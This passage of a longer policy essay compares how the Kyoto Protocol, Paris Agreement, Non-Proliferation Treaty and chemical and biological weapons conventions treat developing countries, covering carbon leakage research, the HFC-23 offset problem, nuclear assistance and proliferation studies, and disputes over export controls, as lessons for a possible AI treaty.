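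This growth does not measure the harm done by the exemption, because China and India were industrialising quickly and would probably have refused any cap that seriously slowed them. The better criticism is that the treaty set no date or level of development at which they should begin negotiating one. When the first period ended, governments had to reopen the whole question, and several countries with targets lost interest. The 2012 Doha Amendment extended Kyoto to 2020, but Canada, Japan and Russia declined new targets. Fu-Bertaux (2012), in *Carbon Doxide Emissions on the Rise as the Kyoto Era Dawns*, estimated that the treaty by then regulated only about 15% of global greenhouse gas emissions.

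### Did the limits move emissions to exempt countries?

Leakage is a more direct drawback of an exemption. It can happen through trade in goods or through fuel prices. If capped countries burn less oil and coal, world prices fall and other countries burn more.

Economists express leakage as the increase in emissions in exempt countries divided by the reduction in capped ones. Before Kyoto took effect, they estimated it with simulations of the world economy. Most of the results that Aichele and Felbermayr cite lie between 5% and 40%, but one is 130%, which would mean that the limits increased global emissions. The results vary so widely because they depend heavily on assumptions about how easily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods.

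In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011), the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr looked at what had happened after countries ratified the protocol. They calculated the carbon dioxide emitted inside each of 40 countries, which together produced over 80% of the world's emissions. They also calculated each country's carbon footprint, which adds the emissions from making its imports and subtracts those from making its exports. They then compared how these figures changed between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007 in countries that had accepted caps and in countries that had not.

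A simple comparison could mislead, because governments that already expected their emissions to fall may have been more willing to accept a cap. The two researchers therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto commitments. Governments that favour international agreements tend to accept both, but joining the court should have no direct effect on emissions.

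*Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012) found that Kyoto commitments cut domestic emissions by about 7% from what they would otherwise have been, but did not reduce carbon footprints. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points, compared with 17 in an earlier draft. The paper concludes that Kyoto had "at best no effect" on worldwide emissions.

That conclusion is stronger than the data can support. The data end in 2007, a year before the caps began to apply, so they capture only the policies governments adopted in preparation. China had also joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before most countries ratified Kyoto. Comparing the two groups removes the part of China's export boom that affected all importers equally, but not any shift towards Chinese goods that was stronger in Europe or Japan for reasons unrelated to climate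 policy.

Aichele and Felbermayr's other study, published in 2015, addresses some of these problems by examining trade between pairs of countries in 12 industries. They compared pairs in which only the importer had a cap with other pairs, and controlled for everything that affected a country's trade with all its partners in a given year. They found that when only the importer had a cap, its imports carried about 8% more carbon than they would have without the cap, and the carbon emitted per unit of imports rose by about 3%. The effect was clear in at least five industries, including metals, paper, and mineral products such as cement, but not in textiles or wood.

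The two results imply very different amounts of leakage. Suppose a country would have emitted 100 units of carbon without a cap, and producing its imports from exempt countries emitted another 20. A 7% domestic cut saves seven units, while an 8% rise in the carbon in those imports adds 1.6. Leakage is then about 23%, well within the range of most simulations. To cancel the saving, the imports would have to carry almost 88 units of carbon at the start. The trade study is therefore better evidence for partial leakage than for a complete failure of the limit.

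A 2008 World Bank study of carbon taxes and trade in goods, by contrast, found no evidence of leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr object that it measured the goods traded instead of the carbon emitted in making them, and did not account for countries choosing their own climate policies. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) did measure the carbon in trade, and found no evidence that the European Union's emissions trading system had pushed manufacturing emissions abroad. But that system gave many free permits to industries exposed to foreign competition, and permit prices were low for much of the period, so the finding is weak evidence of what a strict limit would do.

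A limit with 23% leakage still keeps more than three-quarters of its benefit. But Kyoto had no trade ban like the ozone treaty's, so factories in exempt countries could sell carbon-intensive goods to capped countries without penalty.

### The Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23

Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism did give exempt countries a reason to reduce emissions. A project in a developing country, such as a wind farm, earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air. Governments and companies in capped countries could buy the credit and emit one more tonne themselves. They saved money because reductions were often cheaper in developing countries.

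The scheme could at best leave global emissions unchanged, because each credit allowed a tonne of emissions elsewhere. A credit for a reduction that would have happened anyway, or for a gas produced only to be destroyed, therefore increased the total. Officials had to compare each project's emissions with a baseline, their estimate of what it would have emitted without the scheme. Nobody could observe those hypothetical emissions, and the project's owners profited if the estimate was too high.

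The most notorious projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from factories making HCFC-22, which is used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The rules treated a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In Wara (2007), *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, the legal scholar Michael Wara questioned how much of the market's money these projects absorbed. A year later, Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, calculated what the credits were worth to a factory:

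| For each kilogram of HCFC-22 produced | Amount |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 waste, at 3% of output | 0.03 kg |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 351 kg |
| Value of the credits at €10 a tonne | €3.51 |
| Cost of destroying the HFC-23 | €0.09 |
| Wholesale price of the HCFC-22 | about €1.60 |

The credits were worth 39 times the cost of destroying the gas and more than twice as much as the product itself, and almost every eligible factory joined. Wara's figures imply about 83 million credits a year, worth some €830 million, for destroying gas at a cost of about €21 million. A fund that paid only the extra cost of compliance, as the Multilateral Fund does for ozone chemicals, could have bought the same reductions for a small fraction of the price. Wara recommended such a fund.

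Factories could earn more by producing more HCFC-22 or by running the process less efficiently, so that it created more waste. The scheme's board tried to prevent this by excluding new factories and giving no credit for waste above 3% of output. Waste averaged 2.99% in the participating factories' baseline data, although the chemical company DuPont had achieved 1.3% at an American plant. The participating factories' output also grew by 50% during the baseline years, while analysts had expected 33%. Wara acknowledged that ordinary demand might explain the extra output.

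*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found stronger evidence in the factories' later records. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not earn credits for destroying it. The scheme's rules also seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. Demand for refrigerants does not easily explain this pattern, because it would not have risen and fallen with each factory's eligibility for credits.

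Even so, the net effect on emissions may have been small. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, studied 12 projects and found that uncredited reductions nearly matched the excess credits. Suppose a factory that would have emitted 90 units raised its baseline to 100, and so received ten false credits in the first year. If its waste would later have grown to 110 units without the scheme, it then destroyed ten units without credit. The result depends on how fast output would have grown, and the projections they used for waste from developing countries between 2002 and 2013 range from 84,000 to 145,000 tonnes. The finding also doesn't justify the price, since buyers paid far more than destroying the waste cost.

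The payments gave governments an interest in leaving the gas unregulated. China taxed the revenue from these credits at 65%. If the law had required factories to destroy HFC-23, they could no longer have claimed to do so because of the credits. Factories outside the scheme continued to release the gas, and Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) reported that total emissions were still rising. The European Union stopped accepting the credits after April 2013. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the projects would release about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they stopped destroying the gas.

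### Self-set duties under the Paris Agreement

Governments began to abandon the fixed list at Copenhagen in 2009. They agreed to aim to keep warming below 2°C but let each country choose how to address its emissions (Congressional Research Service, *Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, 2010). The Paris Agreement of 2015 turned this approach into a treaty. Every five years, each party must submit a plan for its own emissions, called a nationally determined contribution, which should go further than its last. Parties must report on their progress but have no legal duty to achieve the targets they set.

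The agreement keeps some special treatment for developing countries. Developed countries should take the lead with absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, while the agreement encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. It names no countries in either group, so a state can take on more as it grows without having to leave a list or admit that it no longer counts as developing.

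Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement, including China and India. China first promised that its emissions would peak around 2030, then announced in September 2025 that it would cut them by 7–10% from their peak by 2035. It had no absolute target under Kyoto. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, even though the agreement did not exempt developing countries. This weakens the argument that the exemption alone had kept the United States out of Kyoto.

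The Paris Agreement gained wider participation than Kyoto by accepting weaker limits. A government can choose a target that it expects to meet without new policies, and the other parties can criticise the choice but cannot overrule it. In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century if every country carried out its plan in full, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C. Kyoto's limits were firmer for the countries that accepted them, but they covered a shrinking share of global emissions.

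### Past emissions and promised money

Developing countries defend their lighter duties mainly by pointing to past emissions. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so today's warming reflects everything emitted since industrialisation. The United States has produced about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, and India about 3%. Emissions per person also differed widely when governments negotiated Kyoto. In 1995 the average American caused 19.26 tonnes of emissions and the average Indian 0.85, according to Aichele and Felbermayr's data.

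In 2007, China's net exports of carbon in traded goods equaled 30% of its domestic emissions. Some of the emissions growth that American senators had warned about therefore came from making goods for consumers in rich countries, which did not count those emissions as their own.

These are good reasons for rich countries to cut emissions first and to pay more, but they do not justify an exemption that never ends. Countries' shares of historical emissions also change over time. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, calculated in 2024 that China's cumulative emissions had overtaken those of the European Union.

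The other grievance concerns money. At Copenhagen, developed countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. By the OECD's count, they reached only $83.3 billion in 2020 and first passed the target in 2022. Most of the public money came as loans. In Baku in 2024, they agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, and India's delegate rejected the $300 billion as far too small. Many developing countries have made part of their Paris targets conditional on outside finance, so a shortfall in that finance also reduces the emissions cuts they are committed to making.

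## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: access to technology in return for restraint

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, Chad and Germany have made the same promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty does not give poorer countries lighter duties or more time, but it offers them access to reactors, nuclear medicine and other peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Some AI treaty drafts copy this exchange. Unlike Kyoto's exemption, the exchange leaves every limit in place, but some of the technology for peaceful uses also brings a country closer to a bomb.

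### The terms of the bargain

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet this definition, and all other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. A state's category does not depend on its wealth or change as the state gets richer. China was very poor in the 1960s but belongs to the privileged group, while Japan and West Germany, which were richer, joined as non-nuclear-weapon states.

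The first three articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, held by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), set out the main duties. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear explosives to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from making or receiving them. Article III requires those states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to detect missing material.

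In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Parties that can help should do so, with consideration for the needs of developing regions. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

These promises are much vaguer than the duties. Article III sets deadlines for negotiating inspection agreements, but Article IV sets no amount of money and Article VI no date. A non-nuclear-weapon state can therefore breach its obligations in a way that inspectors can prove, while a donor or a nuclear-weapon state can do very little for decades without clearly breaching anything.

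### CIRUS and the 1974 test

Governments were exchanging nuclear technology for promises well before 1970. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower launched in the 1950s, the United States offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for assurances against misuse. American officials also wanted influence. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, quotes a 1957 National Security Council report arguing that American leadership in peaceful uses would make other countries readier to accept safeguards.

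India was an early recipient of such help. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), Canada agreed in 1955 to build it a 40-megawatt research reactor, CIRUS, and supplied half of the first uranium fuel. The United States supplied the other half and the heavy water, which slows neutrons. Probe International (2002), a Canadian campaign group, puts the cost at $17 million and describes the reactor as essentially a gift of foreign aid. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not exist until 1957, so Canada had no international inspectors to rely on.

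A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A reactor like CIRUS turns some of its uranium into plutonium, roughly one gram a day for each megawatt of heat. Running at 40 megawatts for 70% of the time, it would produce about 10 kg a year, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. But the plutonium stays inside highly radioactive used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it, and India built such a plant itself.

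In May 1974 India exploded a device that contained plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its promise. This claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because engineers were still studying nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and release gas, and Article V of the NPT promises parties the benefits of such explosions. The NPT, which India had refused to join, rules out India's argument by banning all nuclear explosive devices for non-nuclear-weapon states, whatever their purpose.

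CIRUS is therefore poor evidence that the treaty failed. It does show the risk of supplying equipment with no way to take it back, while relying on a promise whose key term nobody has defined.

### The exporters' controls

After the test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body that agrees common rules for nuclear exports. From 1975 its members began to hold back technology for reprocessing and for enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA stopped providing help with either in 1977. The United States also tried to stop other suppliers' planned sales of these technologies to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller finds that in every case it prevented at least part of the sale or secured stricter safeguards.

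A large gap remained because a country outside the treaty could import a reactor under safeguards and build a second one nearby without inspection. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the importing country's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. NPT members without nuclear weapons already met it under Article III, so the new rule mainly affected countries that had stayed out. This trade penalty for non-members came 22 years after the NPT took effect, whereas the Montreal Protocol had one almost from the start.

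The United States later made an exception for India. In July 2005 President Bush agreed to sell it nuclear fuel and reactor parts, although India had nuclear weapons and remained outside the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann, in his dissertation *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), attributes the decision to American interest in India as a counterweight to China. The agreement made the treaty look like a worse bargain for countries that had given up nuclear weapons to gain access to nuclear technology.

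Developing countries complain that export controls deny them what Article IV promises. The treaty has no list of forbidden peaceful technologies, and the exporters wrote their rules without the importers' consent. In the mid-1970s developing countries organised within the IAEA to resist a shift of money and attention from assistance to inspections. (The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological exports, faces a similar complaint.)

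The complaint is only partly right about the total amount of help. The IAEA's spending on technical cooperation, which covers training, equipment and advice, grew from $1.4 million in 1962 to over $36 million in 1985 after adjusting for inflation, and it paid out $114 million in 2010. The complaint is stronger about which countries get help directly from other governments. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation and found very little sign that concern about the spread of weapons shaped them. Suppliers favoured allies and countries that shared their enemies. His dissertation also found that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive technology, and countries that had legally renounced them were less likely to. If that is correct, suppliers have often provided technology with little regard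 for the restraint it was meant to secure.

### Does peaceful help spread nuclear weapons?

Researchers have used these agreements to test whether CIRUS was typical. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann compared countries' agreements from 1950 to 2000 with their later weapons programmes. He found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. He argues that such help makes a weapons programme cheaper because it leaves behind trained scientists, equipment and a nuclear bureaucracy. In his view, even research reactors and training have this effect, so no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

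Four researchers responded to Fuhrmann a year later in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), published in the same journal. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had studied a much narrower kind of help: assistance with weapon design, large transfers of bomb material, and help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. Only twelve countries had received it, from six suppliers. It matters a great deal for Article IV whether ordinary cooperation is dangerous or only this sensitive kind, because withholding a few technologies under a treaty is much easier than withholding all of them.

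Fuhrmann's findings also leave some doubt about whether cooperation agreements cause weapons programmes. If governments that already want a bomb seek more agreements, and suppliers grant them, agreements and weapons programmes will be correlated even if the agreements have no effect.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tried to separate these explanations in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), a study of IAEA technical cooperation. For each country and year from 1972 to 2000, they counted projects related to nuclear fuel production or reactors, including uranium prospecting, fuel manufacture and reactor design but excluding waste management. They then tested whether countries with more of these projects were more likely to have an active weapons programme the following year, allowing for military disputes, rivals with nuclear weapons, economic capacity and other likely causes.

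Countries with more such projects were more likely to have a weapons programme. The average country had 0.7 projects, and its predicted chance of having a weapons programme in a given year was 0.14%. With 4.1 projects, the chance rose to 0.75%, about five times as high but still small because very few countries ever seek nuclear weapons. For a country with Iran's characteristics in 2000, a similar increase in projects raised the predicted chance by 12 percentage points. Cooperation agreements between governments, which Fuhrmann had blamed, had no clear effect once Brown and Kaplow accounted for IAEA projects, though their data begin more than twenty years after his.

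Brown and Kaplow also looked at projects three years before a weapons programme began. Countries with more fuel-cycle projects were still more likely to start a weapons programme, which suggests that help sometimes comes before the decision. But the result was statistically weak, and a government may privately decide to build a bomb several years before the date outsiders give for the start of its programme. Brown and Kaplow think the influence probably runs in both directions.

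Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion by asking whether nuclear power programmes lead to weapons. He compared the chance that a country would start seeking nuclear weapons in a given year, from 1954 to 2000, according to whether it had a power reactor. The last column multiplies that chance by the number of observations:

| Situation | Country-years observed | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year | Implied number of programmes |
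|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |

The second row's alarming contrast with the first depends on about four cases, including Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began. Wealth and industry also explain much of the difference, because industrial countries are better able to build both power stations and bombs. When Miller allowed for this, countries with a reactor operating or under construction had 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, but the increase was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds about sevenfold. In seven of his nine main models, the association between reactors and seeking weapons was negative.

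Power reactors also made little difference to whether a country that sought a bomb acquired one. Four of the nine countries that had a nuclear power programme while seeking a bomb succeeded (44%), compared with three of the eight that had no such programme (37.5%). These numbers are so small that moving North Korea from the second group to the first changes the rates to 50% and 28.5%. Miller's data are good evidence against a large effect, but they do not rule out a modest one.

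His finding does not cover CIRUS, because he leaves out research reactors. Fuhrmann's data include them, along with many agreements that never led to a power station. More than twenty countries in his data signed an agreement on nuclear power but did not begin to build a reactor. The studies disagree less than they appear to, because a country can use a research reactor or a uranium project to learn how to make bomb material without ever generating nuclear electricity.

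### Fuel technology, medicine and farming

Brown and Kaplow's results suggest that the kind of help matters more than the amount. Countries with weapons programmes took part in many more fuel-cycle projects than other countries, but in slightly fewer medical and industrial projects. If they had just been more enthusiastic about nuclear science in general, they would have taken part in more projects of every kind.

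Some cases support this. Between 1987 and 1994 the IAEA gave North Korea about $400,000 of help with finding uranium. A former IAEA inspector told Brown and Kaplow that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that IAEA projects had helped to develop, and that Pakistan processed it in a plant the agency had also supported. Officials elsewhere had little chance of noticing the risk, because project lists gave so little information. Of 1,565 projects that the American government examined for possible weapons risks between 1998 and 2006, only 3% had a description longer than a title.

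Training doctors to treat cancer with radiation, or using radioactive materials to improve crops, contributes much less to a weapons programme than fuel-cycle assistance does. It may give a country more people who understand radiation, but it supplies neither bomb material nor the means to make it. These uses are a large part of what developing countries receive. In 2010 health and medicine took 17.9% of the IAEA's project spending and agriculture 14%, while fuel-cycle projects took less than 6%. The agency could have ended fuel-cycle projects, its riskiest assistance, and kept more than nine-tenths of the programme.

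Even medical equipment needs some checking. In 1998 Iraq, which was under a United Nations embargo that allowed medical imports, ordered several machines for breaking up kidney stones and 120 extra electronic switches as spare parts. The same kind of switch can detonate a nuclear weapon. Germany approved the machines, but Iraq never received the spare switches, according to Fuhrmann. The medical use was harmless and the number of spare switches made the order suspicious, so a supplier could refuse the spares and still provide the machines.

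### How access can restrain the recipient

Access can also make a country less likely to build a bomb, because suppliers can withdraw it. Most power reactors need enriched uranium fuel, which few countries produce. A government that relies on imported fuel risks losing part of its electricity supply if suppliers discover a weapons programme. Its reactors also bring foreign engineers and inspectors into the country.

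Taiwan began a weapons programme and a nuclear power programme around the 1970s. When the United States pressed it to accept tighter controls in 1977, most officials at a meeting about the demand argued that Taiwan had to agree. They expected nuclear power to provide half of Taiwan's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. The United States put similar pressure on South Korea, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors unless South Korea gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both governments ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

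Sweden's planners had meant to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear power, using the power programme to hide the weapons work. By the early 1960s they found that reactors using enriched American fuel made more financial sense. The United States had deliberately kept this fuel cheap and supplied it on condition of American inspections. Sweden's nuclear power programme came to depend on a country that opposed a Swedish bomb.

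Miller acknowledges that these are easy cases for his argument, because all three governments were friendly with the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea also feared losing American military protection. He has broader evidence that power programmes attract attention. American intelligence agencies underestimated progress towards a bomb in 14.8% of assessments of countries with a power reactor operating or under construction, and in 51.5% of assessments of countries without one. Countries seeking weapons were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year if they had a power programme. But the intelligence figures come only from declassified documents, and governments may be slow to release their worst mistakes.

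France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons despite having nuclear power programmes. The last three used those programmes to justify building fuel-cycle plants, which then produced their bomb material. Dependence on suppliers restrained Taiwan and South Korea while they lacked such plants. A country that can make its own fuel loses less if suppliers cut it off, so helping a country make its own fuel both makes it more able to build a bomb and weakens the main means of stopping it.

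### Is there a right to enrich uranium?

Enrichment is the hardest case for the bargain because the same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235, the isotope needed for both. To reach 3%, enough for some power reactors, a plant has to remove about 767 of the other atoms. Removing a further 225 brings the uranium to 90%, suitable for weapons. This count ignores the uranium-235 that a real plant loses in its waste, but it shows why a country that has made reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for weapons material.

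Article IV does not mention enrichment. Governments that claim a right to enrich can point out that it covers the "production" of nuclear energy as well as its use, and applies to all parties "without discrimination". It would be odd if the treaty allowed Japan and the Netherlands to make fuel but not Iran. Opponents reply that the right applies only in conformity with Articles I and II, so a government cannot rely on it while seeking a bomb. Applying that condition requires first establishing whether the government is seeking one.

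Iran is the best-known example of this difficulty. It is a party to the treaty, and the United States supplied it with a research reactor and weapons-grade fuel in the 1960s. Iran began to pursue enrichment in the late 1980s, saying its purpose was peaceful. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded with "high confidence" that it had stopped its weapons programme in 2003. They also concluded that it was still enriching uranium and could use that ability for weapons if it chose to. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but they cannot tell from this whether the government will later decide to build weapons.

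Suppliers argue that most countries have no economic need to enrich uranium. An enrichment plant is cheap to run only at a scale far beyond what a few reactors require, and when Brown and Kaplow wrote, no political blockade of fuel had ever interrupted electricity production. Countries that want their own plants answer that imports can be stopped, as Miller's cases from Taiwan and South Korea show. These countries want to escape the dependence that reassures suppliers.

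One compromise is for a country to agree not to make nuclear fuel in return for other nuclear technology. The United Arab Emirates did so in a 2009 deal with the United States, and Taiwan did so later, as Richard Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* recounts. Advocates call this the "gold standard" for nuclear trade. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, disliked the term because it implied that America's other nuclear agreements were inadequate. These deals don't settle whether Article IV includes a right to enrich, since a country can agree not to enrich without conceding that it lacks the right.

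## The chemical and biological weapons conventions: one rule for all and a disputed promise of access

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban their weapons for every party, with no delay or exemption for poor countries. Under Article I of the chemical convention, quoted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons. Developing countries instead obtained a promise of peaceful exchange, much like the one in Article IV of the nuclear treaty, and many of them complain that exporting countries do not keep it.

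An exemption for developing countries would have been hard to defend, because no country needs these weapons to develop its economy and a contagious disease released by one state could spread to all the others. But the chemicals and equipment used to make pesticides and vaccines can also be used to make nerve agents and biological weapons, so a ban on the weapons still affects ordinary trade.

### What Articles X and XI promise

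Article X of the biological convention commits the parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Richard Guthrie's *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025) describes a bargain in which countries give up biological weapons and accept controls, provided that the controls do not hinder peaceful biology. Article XI of the chemical convention similarly requires parties to carry out the treaty in a way that "avoids hampering the economic or technological development" of other parties (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article XI*).

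Neither article sets a sum of money, a date or a list of goods. Article XI comes closest to a firm duty in a later clause, under which parties must not keep restrictions on each other's peaceful chemical trade that are incompatible with the convention. Governments disagree about which restrictions are incompatible, because the convention also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, calls satisfying both duties "a very delicate balancing-act".

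### How the chemical convention combines access with controls

The chemical convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, by their danger and ordinary uses. Companies report to their governments, which send declarations to the OPCW, whose inspectors then visit some of the sites.

| | Example | Annual amount that a site must declare | Annual amount that allows routine inspection | Trade with non-parties |
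|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Over 100 g for most permitted uses | Any declared site | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard agent | Over 1 tonne for most chemicals | Over 10 tonnes for most chemicals | Banned since 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | Exports need a certificate of peaceful use |

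These amounts are the same in every country. A state with little chemical industry has little to declare, so the burden on most poor countries is light even though the rules don't single them out. If a country's industry grows, more of its plants cross the thresholds, and its obligations increase without any negotiation over whether it still counts as a developing country. A compute threshold for AI would work the same way.

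India shows what the same rules for all mean for a developing country with a large chemical industry. Its legislation provides for companies to register and for a national authority to collect data, check declarations and coordinate OPCW inspections. India also had to destroy the roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it declared. The original deadline for both India and the United States was 2007. India finished in 2009, and the United States, which was far richer but had a far larger stockpile, finished in 2023.

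Any party can also request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, according to *Information About the Convention*, published by India's National Authority for the CWC. No government has publicly requested one, so the convention's strongest check remains untested.

The limits on trade with non-parties encourage countries to join, as the ozone treaty's trade bans do, and keep some dangerous chemicals away from places that inspectors cannot visit. The convention has 193 parties, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. The trade limits may have helped persuade countries to join, though many parties had joined before the Schedule 2 ban began.

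### The Australia Group

The main dispute over access concerns trade between members of the conventions. In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment from Western companies, often legally. Australia therefore invited other supplier countries to coordinate their export controls, and they first met in 1985.

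The Australia Group is an informal arrangement, without a treaty, that now includes 42 countries and the European Union. Its members keep common lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment that need an export licence, but each government decides whether to grant one. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving essentially the same sale.

A company can use a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, to make vaccines, but a weapons programme can use it to grow anthrax. The licensing official therefore has the difficult task of judging the buyer's intentions, and may refuse the sale on suspicion without proving that the buyer's government has broken the convention.

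Many developing countries see this as a breach of Articles X and XI. The exporters wrote the lists without them, and the controls can apply even to countries that have joined both conventions and accepted OPCW inspections. Iran, whose soldiers and civilians suffered the attacks that led to the group's creation, is one of its strongest critics. According to CBW Events, some governments consider economic sanctions and any refusal to license goods for peaceful use contrary to Article X.

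Exporting governments reply that both conventions forbid them to help others acquire the weapons, and that they must check their exports to comply. Mexico joined the Australia Group in 2013 and India joined in 2018, so the dispute doesn't divide rich countries neatly from poor ones.

The complaint is stronger for chemicals than for biology, because an official considering a chemical export can draw some confidence from the OPCW's inspections in the buyer's country. The biological convention has no inspectors, so officials considering biological exports have to rely on national intelligence and the buyer's assurances. Verifying biological laboratories might therefore make exporters more willing to sell to them, which would give countries that want more access a reason to want verification too.

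### Why the biological protocol failed in 2001

Compliance with the biological convention is hard to check. Inspectors can compare the amount of a chemical entering a factory with the amount leaving it, but this doesn't work for microbes, which reproduce and die. The convention also bans pathogens according to their purpose, and a laboratory developing a vaccine may have the same ones as a weapons programme. Government experts nevertheless identified 21 possible verification measures in 1993 and concluded that some would strengthen the convention. Negotiations on a binding protocol began two years later. By 2001 the chairman's draft included declarations of important facilities, visits to check them and investigations of suspected breaches.

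The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and that visits could reveal secrets about biological defences and companies' products. They also worried that the protocol might weaken export controls, which connects their decision to the dispute over access. But they rejected the whole approach to verification, so different wording on exports would probably not have changed their answer.

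The other negotiators had not settled the question of access either. Some developing countries wanted a way to challenge refused exports, and some wanted to end the Australia Group's controls on exports between parties. Exporting countries would not let an international body overrule their licensing decisions. CBW Events reports that Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who was in Geneva for the last stages of the talks, later recalled wide disagreements on many fundamental issues. Even without the American rejection, the parties might not have agreed on a text.

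The talks required consensus, so the American refusal ended them, although several delegations wanted to continue. The argument over access may have used up time in earlier years, but it was not the immediate cause of the failure.

### The working group since 2022

Verification stayed off the agenda for 21 years. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to consider it along with six other subjects, including cooperation under Article X. They also decided to develop two permanent mechanisms, one for cooperation and one for scientific advice, in a decision reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Governments expect to adopt the two mechanisms together. Verification is less closely linked to them, but all three are part of the same report, which the group has to agree on by consensus.

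Under the current plan, a steering group of about 20 states would oversee cooperation projects, and a trust fund would pay for them. Donors and recipients have argued over almost every part of this arrangement. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) describes a proposal that most countries requesting help should pay 15% of a project's cost. Supporters thought this would make recipients more committed to the projects, while opponents thought even a small charge would keep poor countries out. Delegates agreed on compromise wording in February 2026. At the same session, they debated whether a party giving more than 10% of the fund's annual target, or an outside donor giving more than 20%, should be able to observe the steering group, according to *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026). Some feared this would give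 donors too much influence, while others feared donors would give less without it.

It is unclear whether the mechanism would bring in new money. By Littlewood and Lentzos's count, a separate programme, the Global Partnership, had launched over 311 projects worth more than $1.6 billion since 2016. The biological convention's own annual budget is only about $2 million. Guthrie thinks the best test of the mechanism is whether it attracts money that donors would not have given anyway, and notes that delegates have seldom discussed this. In August 2026 the United States objected to contributions from non-members of the convention, such as the European Union. The Netherlands warned that it probably would not contribute if the EU could not.

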